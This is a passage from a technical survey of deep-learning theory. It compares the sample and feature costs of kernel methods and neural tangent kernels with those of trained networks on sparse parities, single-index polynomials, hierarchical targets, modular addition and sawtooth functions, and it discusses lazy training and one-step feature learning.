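random ReLUs, where Θ hides constant factors. If L/ε stays fixed as d grows, this number is polynomial in d, with a degree proportional to L²/ε². Once L/ε reaches √d, the number is exponential in d. Yehudai and Shamir's neuron has an L/ε of order d³, far beyond that point, although their inputs are Gaussian.

Both the upper and the lower bound use the waves sin(π⟨K, x⟩), where K is a vector of integers. These waves are uncorrelated on the cube, and they oscillate faster as K gets longer. A function with Lipschitz constant L has very little of its variance in waves with K much longer than L/ε, so for the upper bound it is enough to approximate the slower waves. Random ReLUs can do this because each wave depends on a single projection of x. For the lower bound, the slower waves are smooth enough to be targets, so by the dimension bound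 the number of features must be at least proportional to the number of these waves.

Hsu and colleagues also give an explicit hard function, a multiple of sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ)), where ℓ grows with L²/ε². The function depends on only one direction in the input space, but with d = 100 and L/ε = 40, their formula gives ℓ = 5, and approximating the function takes at least 18.8 million random ReLUs.

### Polynomials and the dᵏ threshold

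The resources that fixed features need to learn a polynomial follow a simple rule. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, took inputs uniform on the sphere of radius √d, which resemble Gaussian inputs when d is large. They considered kernels that do not change when both inputs are rotated together, which on the sphere means that the kernel depends only on the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that the infinite-width tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any fixed depth is of this type, and that the choice among such kernels makes little qualitative difference.

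The theorem applies when the sample size is well inside the range from d^ℓ to d^(ℓ+1). Kernel ridge regression then has the same error as the best polynomial of degree ℓ, up to a vanishing term, and no other method using a rotation-invariant kernel can do better. Random features follow the same rule, with the number of features in place of the number of samples. Features from the gradients with respect to the inner weights can fit polynomials one degree higher, because each hidden unit supplies d of them. These results hold for each individual target function, not just the worst one.

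Since the error changes only near whole powers of d, the learning curve falls in steps. Take a ReLU neuron with weights of length 1 and no bias. Its Hermite coefficients give the share of its variance that remains unexplained at each stage:

| Number of samples | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| Well below d | 100% |
| Between d and d² | 27% |
| Between d² and d⁴ | 3.3% |
| Between d⁴ and d⁶ | 1.4% |

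There is no step at d³ because this neuron has no degree-3 part. A kernel method can reach any fixed error with polynomially many samples, but the required power of d grows as the allowed error shrinks. Training a single neuron takes about d log d samples.

Expanding the kernel in powers of ⟨x, x′⟩/d shows where the steps come from. This ratio is 1 when the two inputs are the same, but typically about 1/√d for two different training inputs, so its k-th power is about d^(−k/2) for different inputs. With far fewer than dᵏ samples, the degree-k part of the kernel matrix (after removing contributions from lower degrees) is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This part helps the method fit each training label but does nothing to predict the label of a new input. It has the same effect as increasing the ridge penalty λ, which helps explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found that a penalty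 close to zero gives the lowest error. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the same effect in linear regression, where the effective penalty can stay positive even as λ goes to zero.

In simulations with d between 20 and 100, Ghorbani and colleagues fitted random features to the quadratic function that adds the squares of half the coordinates and subtracts the squares of the rest, and the fit was no better than the null predictor. The gradient features of the inner weights could learn this function, but they also did no better than the null predictor on the cubic function Σᵢ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ). A network whose hidden weights pointed along the coordinate axes had a much lower error on the cubic. Ghorbani and colleagues chose those weights using knowledge of the target, so the simulation shows that good features exist, but not that training would find them.

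### When the threshold is wasteful

A kernel without rotation symmetry could do better on one particular target, but not on a whole family. Let the target be a fixed degree-k polynomial of ⟨u, x⟩, where u is an unknown direction. On the sphere, the target has mean square 1 and is uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. The degree-k functions on the sphere that are uncorrelated with all lower degrees form a space of dimension D, about dᵏ/k!. By symmetry, any fixed function of mean square 1 has a squared correlation with the target of at most 1/D, averaged over u. The argument behind the dimension bound shows that every kernel method with n samples therefore has an average squared error of at least 1 − n/D. For d = 100 and k = 3, D is 171,600, so a kernel method with 17,160 samples has an average squared error of at least 0.9.

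Every learner needs about dᵏ samples to learn arbitrary degree-k polynomials, up to lower-order factors. Suppose the D coefficients are drawn independently from a normal distribution. Each label then gives one linear equation in the coefficients, so n labels leave at least a fraction 1 − n/D of the variance undetermined. Kernel ridge regression also needs about dᵏ samples, so it is optimal up to those factors.

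A single-index polynomial with a known link function has only d unknown parameters, the coordinates of u, but it is about as hard for a kernel method to learn as an arbitrary polynomial of the same degree. Features fixed in advance have to cover all D dimensions because u might point anywhere. A trained network can turn its hidden weights towards u, but how much this helps depends on the target. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) summarises earlier work in which the number of samples grows as a power of d, with an exponent set by the target's structure. That exponent can be well below k or close to it.

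### Sparse functions on the cube

The same threshold applies to inputs made of uniform random bits. A function of k unknown coordinates is a linear combination of parities on at most k coordinates. For fixed k and large d, there are about dᵏ/k! of these parities, and linear regression on all of them learns any such function from roughly dᵏ samples. The dimension bound shows that fixed features cannot do much better, because these functions include all the k-sparse parities. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, extended the stepwise description of kernel ridge regression to a wider class of input distributions, including uniform bits.

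With fewer samples than the threshold, a kernel can learn only the lower-degree parts of the target. A parity on k coordinates has none, so well below the threshold a rotation-invariant kernel does no better than the null predictor. For the majority of three unknown coordinates with d = 1000, a kernel can learn the linear part from a few thousand samples, which leaves a squared error of about ¼. Learning the cubic term takes on the order of 166 million samples, the number of possible triples of coordinates.

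The linear part of majority also identifies the three relevant coordinates. A learner that used this information could fit the cubic term by considering only one triple, but a kernel method cannot, because its features are fixed in advance. A parity on uniform bits has no lower-degree terms that identify its coordinates, and it is hard for gradient descent too. Later results on biased parities show that shifting the average of the bits away from zero can make parities much easier for networks to learn.

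### Hierarchical targets

Some targets build a complicated function out of the outputs of a simpler one. As an example, let S be an unknown set of five of 100 uniform random bits, and let

y = (1/√5) Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ + ½x_S,

where x_S is the parity on S. A linear predictor can learn the sum from a few hundred samples, which leaves a squared error of ¼ from the parity. Project the features and the targets onto the degree-5 parities, and the dimension bound shows that any kernel method with n samples has an average error of at least ¼(1 − n/75,287,520). One million samples can therefore reduce the error only to about 0.247. A network that identified the five coordinates from the sum could reuse them to compute the parity.

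Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, studied targets of this general form, which are the sum of a simple function and a small multiple of a second function applied to the first one's output. They proved that gradient descent on a three-layer residual network, with connections that skip layers, can learn such targets efficiently. For some of them, any kernel method given the same number of examples has a much larger error. In *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), they extended the idea to deeper networks, where training the later layers also corrects errors in the earlier features. Kamath and colleagues observe that the kernel lower bounds for both families follow from their general bound on dimension complexity. In targets like the example above, the simple part still lets the kernel do better than chance, so it fails only at strong learning.

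*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) covers much deeper hierarchies. Each input has many labels, and each label is a simple function of simpler labels or, at the lowest level, of the input. Daniely proves that training a residual network layer by layer learns all the labels from polynomially many samples and does not require knowing the hierarchy in advance. The hierarchy can be deep enough to compute anything that a polynomial-size circuit can.

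This includes parities of any size, if the intermediate labels are partial products of the coordinates. A kernel method trained only on the final label would need about 2ᵈ samples. The comparison favours the network because its training data include the intermediate labels. A learner that fitted one kernel per level, with the simpler labels as inputs, could also use those labels. Daniely's theorem is therefore better evidence of what networks can learn than of a gap between networks and kernels given the same data.

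### Gaussian clusters in an XOR arrangement

In the XOR problem, the inputs form four clusters and the label depends on how two hidden signs combine. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent random signs, let μ₁ and μ₂ be unknown orthogonal vectors, and let

x = s₁μ₁ + s₂μ₂ + z and y = s₁s₂,

where z is Gaussian noise. Opposite clusters have the same label. The average of yx is zero, because each term still contains a random sign or the noise. No linear predictor therefore has any edge. The product ⟨μ₁, x⟩⟨μ₂, x⟩ does correlate with the label, but it is one of about d²/2 quadratic functions that a rotation-invariant kernel has to treat alike. As on the sphere, this suggests that a kernel needs on the order of d² samples if the cluster centres stay at a fixed distance from the origin.

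Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) analysed this kind of problem in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, with the number of samples proportional to d. They showed that a two-layer network with only a few hidden units performs close to optimally, while random features and kernel methods do not. Here the inputs carry information about the relevant directions, because the cluster centres lie along μ₁ and μ₂. But when the centres are at a fixed distance from the origin, they contribute only a small part of the total variance, most of which is noise.

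### When structure in the inputs closes the gap

The results on the sphere seem to conflict with experiments in which kernels come close to networks on image data. In their 2020 paper, Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by the structure of the inputs. They suppose that the target depends only on a subspace of d₀ dimensions, where d₀ is much smaller than d. The inputs have variance r² in each direction of this subspace and variance 1 in all the others. In the theorem on kernel ridge regression, the dimension d is then replaced by an effective dimension

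d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Learning a degree-k polynomial takes about d_eff^k samples, and approximating it takes about d_eff^k random features.

A rotation-invariant kernel gives most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most. The total variance is about r²d₀ + d, so each relevant direction has a share of r²/(r²d₀ + d) of the variance, which is 1/d_eff up to a factor of 2. A product of k relevant directions gets a weight of about 1/d_eff^k, so learning it takes about d_eff^k samples. Once r² reaches d/d₀, the kernel performs as well as it would if restricted to the relevant subspace. If the extra variance lay in irrelevant directions instead, the relevant ones would get a smaller share and learning would be harder.

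Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations with d = 1024, d₀ = 16 and a degree-4 target. The formula gives the following scales for a kernel, leaving out constant factors:

| Variance r² in the relevant directions | d_eff | d_eff⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1024 | About 1.1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | About 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | 65,536 |

In the simulations, kernel error plotted against log n / log d_eff gave roughly the same curve for every value of r², as the theory predicts. The network had lower errors and was less sensitive to r², although its error also rose as r² fell. The theory does not explain that rise. Its theorem on networks shows only that a network whose size depends on d₀ and not on r² can approximate the target, and does not cover training.

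They also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training images of clothing. Most of the variation in these images is in the low spatial frequencies, which also carry most of the information about the labels. On the original images, kernels and random features were about as accurate as a two-layer network. Adding noise to the high frequencies spread the variance over more directions, and the accuracy of the fixed-feature methods fell much faster than the network's. In a second experiment, they replaced the low frequencies with noise of the same covariance, so that the labels depended on the remaining frequencies. The tangent kernel again lost more accuracy than the network, on Fashion-MNIST and, with convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 photographs. These results fit the explanation, but the model is only a rough description of images, whose structure is not confined to a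 linear subspace.

The same reasoning applies to the clustered inputs that Cornacchia and Massoulié study. Each of the d coordinates is a noisy copy of one of a few hidden bits, and the label is any function of these bits. They prove that a two-layer network, trained one layer at a time, needs only on the order of (log d)² samples when the signal is strong. But in this model, a strong signal means that a constant share of the total variance lies along the hidden bits, which makes the effective dimension constant, so a kernel would probably do well too.

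The table below compares the costs, leaving out constant factors.

| Family | Fixed-feature cost | Trained-network cost | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron with weights of length d³, Gaussian inputs, squared error 1/50 | Exponential in d | d log d samples in analyses without a bias | Cannot reach low error, but a linear predictor can have an edge |
| Single-index polynomial with only a degree-k part, inputs on the sphere | dᵏ samples or features; kernel ridge regression achieves this | A power of d that depends on the target | Almost no edge below the threshold |
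| k-sparse parity, uniform bits | dᵏ samples and features; regression on all k-fold products achieves this | A power of d; much less for some biased bits | Almost no edge below the threshold |
| Sum of k unknown bits plus α times their parity | d samples for the sum, dᵏ for the parity | Allen-Zhu and Li prove efficient learning for related targets | Error stays near α² |
| XOR of Gaussian clusters at a fixed distance from the origin | Probably d² samples for rotation-invariant kernels | d samples | Little or no edge with d samples |
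| Degree-k target on d₀ high-variance directions | d_eff^k samples or features | No sharp bound for training; the width needed depends on d₀, not d | Gap closes when r² reaches d/d₀ |

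## Lower bounds for networks trained in the tangent-kernel regime

Kernel lower bounds apply to a trained network only if training leaves its gradient features almost unchanged. Whether this happens depends on the scale of the network's output, the size of its initial weights and the learning rate, as well as its width.

### When training leaves the features unchanged

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call such training "lazy". They compare how fast the loss falls with how fast the gradient features change. For squared loss, training is lazy if

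κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f₀ is the network's initial output, y is the target, and Df₀ and D²f₀ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

The model f = α(w² − 1) has a single weight, which starts at w = 1, and must learn to output 1. Its only gradient feature is 2αw, and κ = 1/(2α). With α = 1, the weight must grow to 1.41, which changes the feature by 41%. With α = 100, the weight must grow only to 1.005, which changes the feature by 0.5%. Both models fit the label, but only the one with α = 100 stays close to its linear approximation.

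Chizat and colleagues prove that any smooth model whose output starts at zero behaves almost like its linearised version during training if its output is multiplied by a large factor α. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the predictions stay within order 1/α of the linearised model's. Large initial weights have a similar effect, as long as the initial output stays bounded. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer ReLU network on a target made of three neurons in 100 dimensions. The network's test error rose with the variance of its initial weights, then levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

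The output of a two-layer network can be written as s times the sum over its m hidden units, with initial weights of order 1. Changing the output by a fixed amount requires each weight to move by about 1/(ms). If s = 1/√m, this movement shrinks as the network widens, which leads to the tangent-kernel limit. If s = 1/m, the movement stays of order 1 at any width. This is the mean-field limit, in which an infinitely wide network still learns features. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the output by about ηms², so η can stay constant when s = 1/√m but must grow in proportion to m when s = 1/m. Misiakiewicz and Montanari therefore attribute lazy training to the choice of parametrization rather than to infinite width, and they note that other infinite-width limits can do better.

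*Neural Tangent Kernel* proves the equivalence only for a bounded training time, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) makes explicit. Chizat and colleagues remove the time limit for strongly convex losses if the model has enough parameters to fit any labels on the training set. The equivalence also fails at large learning rates. Gradient descent on a linear model diverges if the steps are too large, so a network that trains successfully at such a step size cannot be following its linear approximation. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) proves convergence to near a stationary point without assuming the tangent-kernel regime, for a broad class of networks that includes some transformers, so successful training is not evidence that a network behaves like a kernel.

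### From kernel bounds to network bounds

The tangent kernel at initialization does not depend on the labels, so the dimension bound applies to it. A two-layer network with m hidden units and d inputs has m(d + 1) gradient features, one per parameter. Learning the 5-sparse parities on 100 bits to an average error of 0.1 takes 67.8 million features, so the network needs at least 670,879 hidden units. Making the network wide enough does not reduce the number of samples needed, which is also 67.8 million.

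A real network only approximates its linearised version. If the linearised model has a squared error of at least ε, and the two models' predictions differ by δ < √ε in root mean square, then the network's squared error is at least (√ε − δ)². With ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.72.

The dimension bound applies to the average error over a family of targets, but symmetry often extends it to each target. Standard initialization treats all input coordinates alike, so a fully connected network in this regime has the same error on every parity of a given size, when averaged over the initial weights and the training sample.

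### Two informative coordinates among many

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved a lower bound for the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network on a single distribution. Half the time, the label is +1, x₁ is a random sign and x₂ is 0. The rest of the time, the label is −1, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is a random sign. The other d − 2 coordinates are random bits unrelated to the label. Four hidden units can compute the label exactly:

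y = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

With high probability, every predictor the tangent kernel can produce from up to about d² samples misclassifies at least a constant fraction of inputs. A network that minimises the logistic loss plus a small penalty on the squared weights has an error rate of order √(d/n) when trained on n samples, so it can reach any fixed error rate with a number of samples proportional to d.

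This bound holds at infinite width and applies to classification error, not squared error. It is specific to the tangent kernel, because a kernel with the single feature x₁² − x₂² would learn the task immediately. The tangent kernel spreads its weight over infinitely many random features, and a predictor that concentrated on the two informative coordinates would have a very large norm. Wei and colleagues show that with too few samples, any predictor in the span of the training examples relies heavily on the random features, which help it fit the training labels but not predict new ones.

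The result for the network assumes that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds this minimum in polynomial time for infinitely wide networks, but the proof requires a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU. The weight penalty matters because it pulls the weights away from their initial values, which breaks the equivalence with the kernel. In a simulation with 200 examples in 20 dimensions, they trained a network with and without the penalty from the same large initial weights. With the penalty, the weights moved further from their initial values and the network generalised better.

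### Quadratic targets at limited width

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, calculated how much error remains when data is unlimited but width is not. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a quadratic function ⟨x, Bx⟩ plus a constant that makes its mean zero, and each hidden unit squares its input. The width m and the dimension d grow together with a fixed ratio ρ = m/d. Let t be the squared sum of B's eigenvalues divided by d times the sum of their squares. The unexplained shares of the target's variance are then

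- random features: 1 − tρ/(1 + ρ)
- tangent features: (1 − ρ)² + tρ(1 − ρ) for ρ < 1, and 0 for ρ ≥ 1
- trained network: the share of the sum of squared eigenvalues that lies outside the m largest.

In their simulations, d was 450 and the eigenvalues followed an exponential distribution, for which t is about ½. The formulas then give:

| Hidden units | Random features | Tangent features | Trained network |
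|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 95% | 86% | 40% |
| 225 | 83% | 38% | 3% |
| 450 | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The gradient features are products of ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ with the coordinates of x. Their linear combinations can express all of a quadratic function except the part that involves only directions orthogonal to every random vector wⱼ. Those directions make up a fraction 1 − ρ of the input space, and the quadratic functions on them make up a fraction (1 − ρ)² of all quadratic functions, which is the tangent model's error when t = 0. This error matches the dimension bound for a randomly chosen quadratic function, so no other fixed set of the same number of independent features would do better on average. Training does better because it turns the weights towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

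The theorem for the trained network assumes that B has no negative eigenvalues, that the outer weights stay fixed, and that online SGD takes very small steps. The gap closes at m = d, where the tangent model fits about d² coefficients. Ghorbani and colleagues expect a gap to persist at larger widths for higher-degree polynomials, because tangent features with m proportional to d cannot learn general cubic functions.

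### Modular addition

In modular addition, symmetry turns a single target into a family of targets. The task is to find the remainder when the sum of two numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, is divided by p. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) represent each number by a vector with a single 1 in the matching position, so the inputs carry no information about numerical order. In their regression version, the input is a triple (a, b, c), and the label is p if c is the correct remainder and 0 otherwise.

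Suppose we relabel the values of a, b and c in modular addition, using a separate permutation for each. If a network's initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, its expected loss is the same on the relabeled task as on the original. Its expected loss on modular addition therefore equals its average loss over all the relabeled tasks. Mohamadi and colleagues use this to prove that any kernel method with the same symmetry needs to train on a constant fraction of all p³ triples (a, b, c) to bring its expected squared loss below half the null predictor's.

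The calculation used earlier for polynomials on the sphere gives an explicit constant. Once we subtract its mean, the target averages to zero over each of a, b and c separately. Functions with this property form a space of dimension (p − 1)³. By symmetry, a fixed function of mean square 1 explains on average at most a fraction 1/(p − 1)³ of a shuffled target's variance. A kernel method with n triples therefore leaves at least a fraction 1 − n/(p − 1)³ of the variance unexplained.

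In the classification version, the input is a pair (a, b) and the network has one output for each possible c, so one training pair gives the same information as p triples. For p = 61, explaining half the variance takes at least 1,771 of the 3,721 pairs. This bound applies to squared loss, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for classification errors.

Networks outside the tangent-kernel regime can learn from a much smaller fraction of the data. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with squaring units generalises from about p² triples, up to logarithmic factors, if it fits the training data with its largest weight nearly as small as possible. For classification, about p^(5/3) pairs are enough under a similar condition on the margin. Such networks exist, and gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight found them in experiments,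 but no theorem guarantees that it will.

In the tangent-kernel regime, a wide enough network can fit all the training labels without generalising. This may explain grokking, in which a network reaches perfect training accuracy and only much later does well on new inputs. In experiments, the tangent kernel changed far more after the network had fitted its training data than before. Reducing the initial weights, which makes the network leave the regime earlier, shortened or removed the delay.

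A kernel method can also grok if its features depend on the labels. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied a method that alternates between fitting a kernel predictor and using its gradients to reweight the inputs. For p = 61, the method reached perfect test accuracy from a random half of the pairs. With that many pairs, a fixed kernel with the shuffling symmetry leaves at least 47% of the variance unexplained. Half is a constant fraction, so the experiment does not show that the method needs a smaller fraction of the pairs as p grows.

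Test accuracy also depended on which pairs were used for training. When Tomàs and colleagues trained on every pair except those with a = b, the method got all the held-out pairs wrong. Removing one more random pair broke the training set's symmetry under swapping a and b, and test accuracy rose to 98% with a Gaussian kernel.

### The sawtooth on a circle

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, looked for a gap that grows with the depth of the target while the input dimension stays fixed. They start with the tent function

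τ(z) = 2 max(0, z) − 4 max(0, z − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. Applying τ to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so L applications produce a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with L layers of two hidden units each can compute it exactly. Wrapped around a circle, with θ as the angle, the sawtooth is a sum of waves:

g_L(θ) = ½ − (4/π²) [cos(2^(L−1)θ) + cos(3 · 2^(L−1)θ)/9 + cos(5 · 2^(L−1)θ)/25 + …].

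The first wave accounts for 98.6% of the variance.

The sawtooth target's architectural complexity, the size of the network needed to build it, grows only in proportion to L, but its Fourier complexity, the frequency of its main wave, doubles with every layer. On the circle, the tangent kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its natural features are waves, and the weight it gives to frequency k falls as 1/k². This rate comes from a kink in the kernel where the two inputs coincide. Adding layers to the network changes the constant but not the exponent. For tangent kernels of depth 2 to 10, Ganguli and Constantinescu measured exponents between −1.980 and −1.989. The squared kernel norm of a wave therefore grows as k², and that of the sawtooth as 4^L.

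Ganguli and Constantinescu compare tangent-kernel regression with the minimax rate, the smallest error that any method can guarantee over a whole class of targets. For networks with L layers of width w and a suitable norm of at most R, they prove that the minimax squared error with n samples lies between order Lw²R²/n and order L²w²R²/n, up to logarithmic factors, assuming noise with variance of order R². The sawtooth has w = 2 and R at most 6L, so for a fixed error the minimax number of samples is between order L³ and order L⁴. They state that tangent-kernel regression needs on the order of 4^L samples.

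The argument for 4^L has a gap. It applies a lower bound for the hardest function with a given kernel norm to the sawtooth, which may be easier to learn. A direct estimate gives about 2^L samples, up to logarithmic factors. The fitted function can have kinks only at the training inputs, so it needs samples on most of the teeth, but a few per tooth are enough to follow the sawtooth. The advantage over the kernel is still exponential, but it appears at greater depths. Ignoring constants, 4^L exceeds L⁴ for L above 4, while 2^L does so only for L above 16.

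The theorem compares the tangent kernel with the best rate any method could guarantee from the data, not with trained networks. It does not show that any gradient method reaches this minimax rate. The upper bound comes from choosing the best-fitting network in the class, which gradient descent may fail to find. When Ganguli and Constantinescu tried ordinary and residual networks with several optimisers, every run with L of 5 or more ended with a loss of about 1/12, the same as always predicting the mean.

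The kernel did well on smooth targets. For low-frequency cosine waves, it reached an error of about 10⁻¹¹ from 5,000 samples, compared with 10⁻⁷ for a trained network. Ganguli and Constantinescu then tried sparse parities because they wanted a compositional target that gradient descent could learn. They trained two-layer networks of width 512 with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, using the whole training set at every step. The table compares their results with the dimension bound, which is 1 − n/N for N candidate parities.

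| d | k | Samples | Lower bound for kernels | Tangent kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

The tangent kernel's error exceeds the bound in every row, usually by a wide margin. The bound assumes the best possible kernel, but the tangent kernel gives weight to many functions that are useless for this task.

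### Measurements on real data

Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition did worse as their training became lazier, until they were no better than some classical linear methods. In a large 2020 comparison, which *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) summarises, tangent kernels often outperformed finite-width networks but usually did worse than conventional convolutional networks. These mixed results are consistent with the theory, since structure in the inputs can close the gap between kernels and networks.

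Some newer experiments compare a network's tangent kernel before and after training. The architecture and the regression method stay the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from how training changed the features. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) used both kernels to predict the critical temperatures of materials. The two reported errors fell from 21.7 and 31.9 kelvin with the untrained kernel to 2.24 and 7.61 kelvin with the trained one. The trained kernel's accuracy was comparable to the network's. The lower bounds do not apply to the trained kernel, because its features depend on the labels.

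*Depth-induced NTK* (2025) tracked two kinds of tangent kernel, one from the usual large-width limit and one from a large-depth limit, during training on small samples of images. The depth-based kernel was less accurate at initialization. After training, it matched the width-based kernel on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, and was clearly more accurate on CIFAR-10. The ranking of kernels at initialization can therefore poorly predict how useful their features become.

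These measurements show that training can improve the features, but they cannot confirm the growth rates in the theorems. A gap at one sample size could reflect a constant factor or a power of d. A tie would not contradict the theorems, because they concern families of targets and a real dataset has only one target. Testing the growth rates would require varying the dimension and the number of samples while keeping the same kind of target, which is much easier with synthetic data.

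## How gradient descent learns features that kernels lack

In many of the problems above, a few unknown coordinates or directions determine the label. Gradient descent can find these first and then fit a function of them. In one deliberately simple example, it finds them in a single step.

### Biased parities in one step

Malach and colleagues built this example from k-sparse parities, with inputs drawn from a mixture of two distributions. With probability 1 − α, the d bits are uniform. With probability α, they are independent with mean ½, so each bit is +1 three quarters of the time. The label is y = x_S, the product of the k bits in an unknown set S. The input distribution is the same for every S, so unlabelled inputs contain no information about the target.

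The bias gives each bit a weak correlation with the label. If j is in S, then y·xⱼ is a product of only k − 1 bits, because xⱼ² = 1. If j is outside S, it is a product of k + 1 bits. Both products average to zero on the uniform inputs (for k of at least 2), and on the biased inputs every bit contributes a factor of ½. Therefore

- E[y xⱼ] = α · 2^−(k−1) for j in S
- E[y xⱼ] = α · 2^−(k+1) for j outside S.

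The relevant bits are four times as correlated with the label as the others.

The model has d trainable weights θ, which all start at zero. Near zero it computes approximately 2⟨θ, x⟩, so the gradient of its output is 2x and the gradient of the loss is −2E[y x]. One step of size 2^k/(αd) moves the weights to

- θⱼ = 4/d for j in S
- θⱼ = 1/d for j outside S.

The model also contains a fixed subnetwork, which contributes nothing while every weight is at most 2/d. Once some weights reach 3/d, the subnetwork cancels the linear term and outputs the product of all bits whose weights are at least 3/d. After one step, the model therefore computes x_S exactly and has zero loss. This holds even if each gradient entry is off by up to α/2^k, because the weights in S still end up between 3/d and 5/d and the others between 0 and 2/d.

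For d = 100, k = 5 and α = 0.2, the two correlations are 0.0125 and 0.0031, and a step of size 1.6 moves the weights to 0.04 and 0.01. By a standard concentration inequality, about two million samples are enough to estimate all 100 correlations to the required accuracy with 99% probability.

The tangent kernel at initialization is the linear kernel 4⟨x, x′⟩. It can use the same correlations, but only as weights in a sum. The best multiple of the sum of the five correct bits has an edge of about 0.0003.

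No other kernel does well either. For α below ½ and any kernel with p features, Malach and colleagues prove that some target in the family has a loss of at least

½ − α/2 − p/(2N),

where N is the number of candidate parities. For a kernel with unlimited features and norm at most B, a term of order (B²/N)^(1/3) replaces p/(2N). The proof grants the kernel a perfect fit on the biased inputs, which is worth at most α/2, and applies the dimension bound to the uniform ones. In the numerical example, a kernel method with the same two million samples has an average loss of at least 0.389, compared with 0.5 for the null predictor and zero for the trained model.

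The gap becomes super-polynomial when k grows like log₂ d. A gradient accuracy of α/d is then enough, but the number of parities grows faster than any power of d. Since α can be as small as any inverse power of d, so can the edge of every polynomial-size kernel.

Malach and colleagues acknowledge that this model is artificial. It is trained with one large step, most of its weights are fixed, and its architecture is built for parities, so only the choice of bits is left to learn. They therefore also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units on the same problem, with d = 128 and k = 7, using Adam and averaging the results over 20 runs. There are 94.5 billion candidate parities and the network has about 16,500 gradient features, so the lower bound for a kernel of that size is almost exactly ½ − α/2. When α was above zero, the network learned the parity, although nothing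 in its architecture computes products.

### Parities in a two-layer network

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network, again with an input distribution that makes learning easier. The label is the parity of k bits, where k is odd. Half of the inputs are uniform bits. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits are uniform. The product of an odd number of equal bits is their common value, so in these inputs every relevant bit equals the label. Over all inputs, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, and every other bit has zero correlation.

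The first gradient step turns some hidden units into functions of only the sum of the relevant bits. This sum determines the parity. For k = 3, sums of −3, −1, 1 and 3 give parities of −1, 1, −1 and 1. A combination of ReLU units with different slopes can reproduce this zigzag. In the later steps, the hidden weights hardly move, and the output weights learn the right combination.

The theorem assumes exact population gradients, so it gives no sample count. It also uses a ReLU capped at 6, a large first step followed by small ones, and a weight penalty that exactly cancels the initial hidden weights in the first step. The hidden units start in pairs whose outputs cancel. The size of the parity can grow only like d^(1/10), which is about 4 for a million input variables, ignoring constants.

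For the same problem, Daniely and Malach bound the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is 1 for the null predictor. With p features of size at most 1 and weights of length at most B, some target has a hinge loss of at least

½ − B√p / (√2 · 2^k).

For a kernel method to get well below ½, therefore, either the number of features or the norm must be exponential in k. Unlike the bound for biased parities, this one holds only if the kernel is chosen without knowledge of the input distribution. The relevant bits are correlated with each other, so a learner could identify them from unlabelled inputs and design a kernel around them.

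Without such help from the inputs, a network can need far more hidden units to find the relevant bits than to use them. On uniform bits, about k units can represent a known k-bit parity. But Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) show in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that, for k > 2 and a fixed gradient accuracy, a network must start with at least on the order of d^(k−2) sufficiently different units for its gradients to carry any information about an unknown parity.

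### Polynomials of a few directions

Gaussian inputs contain no information about the target, so a network has to find the relevant directions from the labels. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, studied targets that are degree-k polynomials of r unknown directions. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns such a target from about

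d²r + dr^k

samples, under a condition described below, while kernel methods need about d^k. For d = 100, k = 4 and one direction, that is about 10,000 samples compared with 100 million, ignoring constants.

Training has four stages:

1. Estimate the constant and linear parts of the target and subtract them from the labels.
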